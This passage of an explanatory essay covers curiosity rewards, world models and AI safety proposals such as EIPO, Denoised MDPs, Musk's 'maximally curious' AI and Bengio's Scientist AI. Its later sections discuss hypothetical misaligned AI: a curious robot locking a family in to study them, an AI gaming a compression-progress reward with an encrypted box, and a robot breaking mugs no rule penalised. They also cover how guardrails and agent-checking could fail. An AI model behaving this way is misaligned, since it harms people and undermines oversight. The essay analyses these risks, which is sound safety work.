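Among all the policies that achieve the best possible score, the agent should pick the one with the largest bonus. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the program trains two policies together, one for the score alone and one for both rewards. The second maximises $(1+\alpha)r^E + r^I$, and the program keeps adjusting the weight $\alpha$:

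$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\left[J_E(\pi_{\text{both}}) - J_E(\pi_{\text{score}})\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, if the curious policy scores 10 points less than the other policy, $\alpha$ rises by 0.1, which gives curiosity less weight. If it scores more, $\alpha$ falls.

In a small test maze, a goal at the top gave points, while dots in a corridor at the bottom moved to random places in every episode. The dots distracted an ordinary RND agent. With EIPO, $\alpha$ fell for about half a million steps while the agent searched, levelled off when it found the goal, and later rose. On the Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent trained on the score alone, and a 59% chance of beating one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. It did about as well as RND on the games where curiosity helps most. In Carnival, $\alpha$ fell late in training as the score jumped, so a schedule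 that only reduced curiosity would have been wrong for that game.

The gains were less consistent when the Intrinsic Curiosity Module replaced RND. In MIT News' *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, Deepak Pathak, who helped develop that module, wondered how such methods would work on real robots.

EIPO also protects only the score. In its ideal form, it lets the household robot explore whenever this doesn't lower the score, which is good for the robot's world model. But if the designers forgot to deduct points for broken mugs, it also lets the robot break them.

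### Models that leave things out

Another approach is to train the world model to predict only what matters for the task. DeepMind's MuZero does this in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It turns the screen or board into a list of numbers, then predicts how this list would change with each possible action. At each imagined step, it predicts the immediate reward, the eventual outcome and the move that a longer search would choose. Its training doesn't require the list to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

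MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and outscored the best earlier agent on 42 of 57 Atari games. So a model can leave out a great deal and still support very good planning.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such omissions are harmless. A value function $v$ gives each state a number for how much future reward to expect from it. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, a planner repeatedly calculates

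$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they always give the same result. Suppose the robot opens the hall door, and two models agree about the immediate reward but not about what it will find:

| What the robot finds | True probability | Probability in a simpler model | Value for tidying | Value for switching off radios |
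|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, empty hall | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Empty hall with the radio on | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Blocked hall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value for tidying is 2.4 under both the true model and the simpler one, so a tidying robot can leave the radio out of its model. If someone also asks it to switch off radios, the expected value is 0.3 under the true model and 0 under the simpler one, so the simpler model is no longer adequate.

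Grimm and colleagues prove that each additional independent value function can rule out more models. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model of what follows each action has 360 adjustable probabilities. If the policies cover all four actions, five independent value functions leave at most 200 of these free, and ten leave none, so only the true model fits.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. A planner needs to consider only the curtain, because the person controls it and it affects the light. The bird reacts to the curtain but doesn't affect the light. The weather affects the light, but the person can't control it and it doesn't change what they should do. The plane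 is outside the person's control and doesn't affect the light.

Their method divides the model's variables into a part $x$ for planning and other parts for everything else. It then minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + c \cdot I(x; s \mid a)$$

where $s$ is what the agent observes, $a$ its actions and $c$ a constant. The second term penalises information about the world in $x$, so this method pushes in nearly the opposite direction to curiosity. The bird may still help the model reconstruct the image during training, but the planner never sees it. If the owner later asks the robot not to frighten birds, the planner has no variable for them.

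An agent can't safely ignore everything outside its control. Wang and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, which change independently of the car but determine whether it should drive on. Similarly, an ideal model for the household robot would include the teenager, who moves the mugs.

In practice, a program may not reliably separate relevant details, such as a traffic light, from irrelevant ones, such as a plane. Wang and colleagues reported that Denoised MDPs gave better control than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks with several kinds of distraction. But *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) found their performance moderate and more variable, and *HarmonyDream* (2023) suggests that the reward may be too weak a signal to separate relevant details from the rest. *CF-JEPA* (2026) points out that Denoised MDPs still use capacity to model pixels,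 and instead separates what an agent can control from what it cannot, using no reward data.

### What a wide range of goals requires

A narrow task lets an agent get away with a narrow model, so a wide range of tasks might force it to build a wide one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. The agent in their theorem receives a goal made up of steps, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", and chooses its actions accordingly. The theorem assumes that

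- the world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other
- the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

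$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 80% of the time. Its goal is either to press a left button and then succeed on at most $k$ of ten grips, or to press a right button and then succeed on more than $k$. For $k = 7$, the right button gives it a 68% chance of meeting the goal. For $k = 8$, the left button gives it a 62% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches from right to left between 7 and 8. An observer can infer from this switch that the grip works about 80% of the time, without looking inside the robot, which may never have represented the 80% explicitly.

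For this grip, the table shows how the limit on the error depends on the length of the goals and the agent's failure rate.

| Longest goal, $n$ | Error limit if $\delta = 0.1$ | Error limit if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Long goals require an agent to have an accurate model, even if it often fails at them. This doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal. The requirement is also weaker for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error limit for an event with a probability of 0.001 is 0.0047, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

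Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the third assumption. In a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the model extracted from them still fell as they learned to handle longer goals.

Two 2026 extensions dropped the requirements that the agent see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also requires fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests, and proves that the agent's memory must then preserve certain distinctions.

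For example, suppose a robot in the kitchen has to bet on whether a mug will be missing by morning. The probability is 80% if it saw the teenager's shoes by the door earlier, and 20% if it didn't. The kitchen looks the same in both cases. A robot that remembers whether it saw the shoes can win 80% of its bets. If the two cases are equally common, a robot that doesn't remember wins 50% however it bets, which is three eighths fewer than it could have won. If a robot's average shortfall is smaller than that, its memory must distinguish the two cases at least some of the time.

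This goes further than a reward for information gain within a fixed model, which gives the robot no reason to add a variable for the teenager. Bets that depend on the teenager do, because the robot keeps losing them without the distinction. But the bets don't tell it which distinction to add. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can make an agent distinguish states that its goals never test. If the robot is never tested on missing mugs, it can forget the shoes and still get a perfect score.

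### Do tasks do the work of curiosity?

These theorems describe what a capable agent must know, but not how it learned it. In the 20-state experiment, the agents learned from random actions, without any curiosity reward. Random actions work in a tiny world, but in a game like Montezuma's Revenge an agent needs another way to reach the experience it could learn from.

Tasks can also guide exploration if they come in small enough steps. In Craftax, which rewards a series of achievements, the best curious agent that Keller and colleagues tested scored about half as much as one trained on the task. The comparison favours the trained agent, which had practised the achievements used in the test, but it still suggests that a good series of tasks can guide exploration better than curiosity does.

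Breadth of tasks therefore probably explains some of the widening that people credit to curiosity, especially in language models trained on a wide variety of text and problems. But the theorem takes the list of states as given, so even a perfect score shows only that the agent predicts well among those states. Somebody also has to supply the tasks, and an agent that has run out of them needs another reason to look further. Curiosity is the obvious candidate.

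### Would a curious AI spare people?

In 2023 Elon Musk argued that curiosity could make a powerful AI safer. In an April interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News, he proposed an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe, and said it would be unlikely to annihilate people because they are "an interesting part of the universe". He compared this to the way people protect chimpanzees' habitats although they could hunt chimpanzees to extinction. When he introduced the company xAI that July, he planned to make its AI "maximally curious" instead of programming morality into it directly. In a November 2025 podcast with the investor Nikhil Kamath, he listed truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important qualities for an AI, and again argued that it is more interesting for humanity to continue than to be exterminated.

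The argument has some merit, because an agent that plans far ahead to gain information has a reason not to destroy a source of it. Orseau and colleagues' ideal agent similarly avoids traps that would end its learning. People are a rich source of information because they keep inventing things that would be hard to predict.

However, an agent need not treat a source of information well. Biologists find fruit flies very interesting and kill them in large numbers. Suppose the household robot expects 2 bits of information from watching the family for a week, and 5 bits from locking the doors to see how they react. If it seeks only information, it will lock the doors. The blogger Scott Alexander argued more broadly in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that even if people are interesting, leaving them alone on Earth may not be the most interesting thing an AI could do with them. Any protection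 people get from being interesting may also be temporary. The robot that explored the house before risking the cellar stairs eventually tried them, and a curious AI might likewise save its most destructive experiments for last.

An AI might also value understanding in a form that has nothing to do with people. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a powerful AI that pursues Schmidhuber's compression progress. It could build a box that encrypts a string of zeros and later reveals the key. If the string is a million bits long and the key is 256 bits, the output looks random and takes about a million bits to record until the AI has the key. Afterwards, a short program can reproduce the output, so the AI collects a reward of nearly a million bits, then starts again with a new key. An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power would gain at most 256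 bits, the length of the key, but no real machine could try every key.

Musk described an aim, not a formula, so a defender could reply that "understanding the universe" excludes such tricks and that "interesting" includes some respect for people. But then the protection would come mostly from that respect, and a designer who can specify it could add it to the robot's preferences directly, as a penalty of more than 5 bits for locking people in. Curiosity alone seems a weak protection. The theorem shows that a sufficiently thorough explorer eventually destroys itself, so there is little reason to expect such an explorer to be gentler with anyone else.

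### A scientist that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without a drive to act on it. A world model generates theories to explain what people have observed, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system should have no goals of its own in the world, so it would have no reason to interfere with things to see what happens.

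*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan, in which both parts would learn from scratch to approximate exact Bayesian beliefs. A training method called GFlowNets could teach a network to propose theories in proportion to their probability, so that it keeps several good explanations instead of settling on one. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do.

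*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which Bengio wrote with Michael Cohen and others, develops mathematical limits on harm from the idea that a guardrail should judge an action by the worst theory that is still plausible. Suppose a robot is about to mix two cleaning products, and its guardrail blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm. The guardrail gives a 95% probability to a theory under which the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 5% probability to a theory under which it is 90%. The average chance of harm is 4.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot go ahead. A guardrail that used the worst plausible theory would block the action.

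Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *AI and World Models* (2026) reports that nearer-term plans for the system use neural networks for both parts, and that the design's technical feasibility was still an open question in January 2026. The paper also proposes a companion, Engineer AI, which would design devices and prove them safe. Ordinary software would check the proofs, which is much easier than finding them. But a proof that a device is safe in the world depends on a model of the world, so Engineer AI would share Scientist AI's main difficulty.

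One objection is that people could easily use a very good predictor as an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good plans for any well-defined objective. Removing the system's own goals therefore protects people from those goals, but users could still use the system to pursue harmful goals of their own.

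Agents may also improve faster than the models meant to check them. Richens and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect, and suggest extracting a world model from the agent itself, which should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Their procedure would be slow on any realistic scale. A home with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million combinations of state, action and next state, and testing each with 100 bets would require a billion answers from the agent. The examiner also has to supply the list of states, so the procedure could not reveal that the agent had learned a distinction missing from the list.

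The guardrail has a similar weakness. If none of its theories includes the fumes from the two cleaning products, even the most cautious one may rate the mixture as safe. A system that never acts is also less likely to discover such a gap. *AI and World Models* quotes Bengio's expectation that the length of the leading theories will determine how much real-world information the system needs. That would be encouraging if short theories explain a lot, but the system would still need information from the right place. Even if Scientist AI worked out that checking the garage would be informative, a person or another machine would have to check it.
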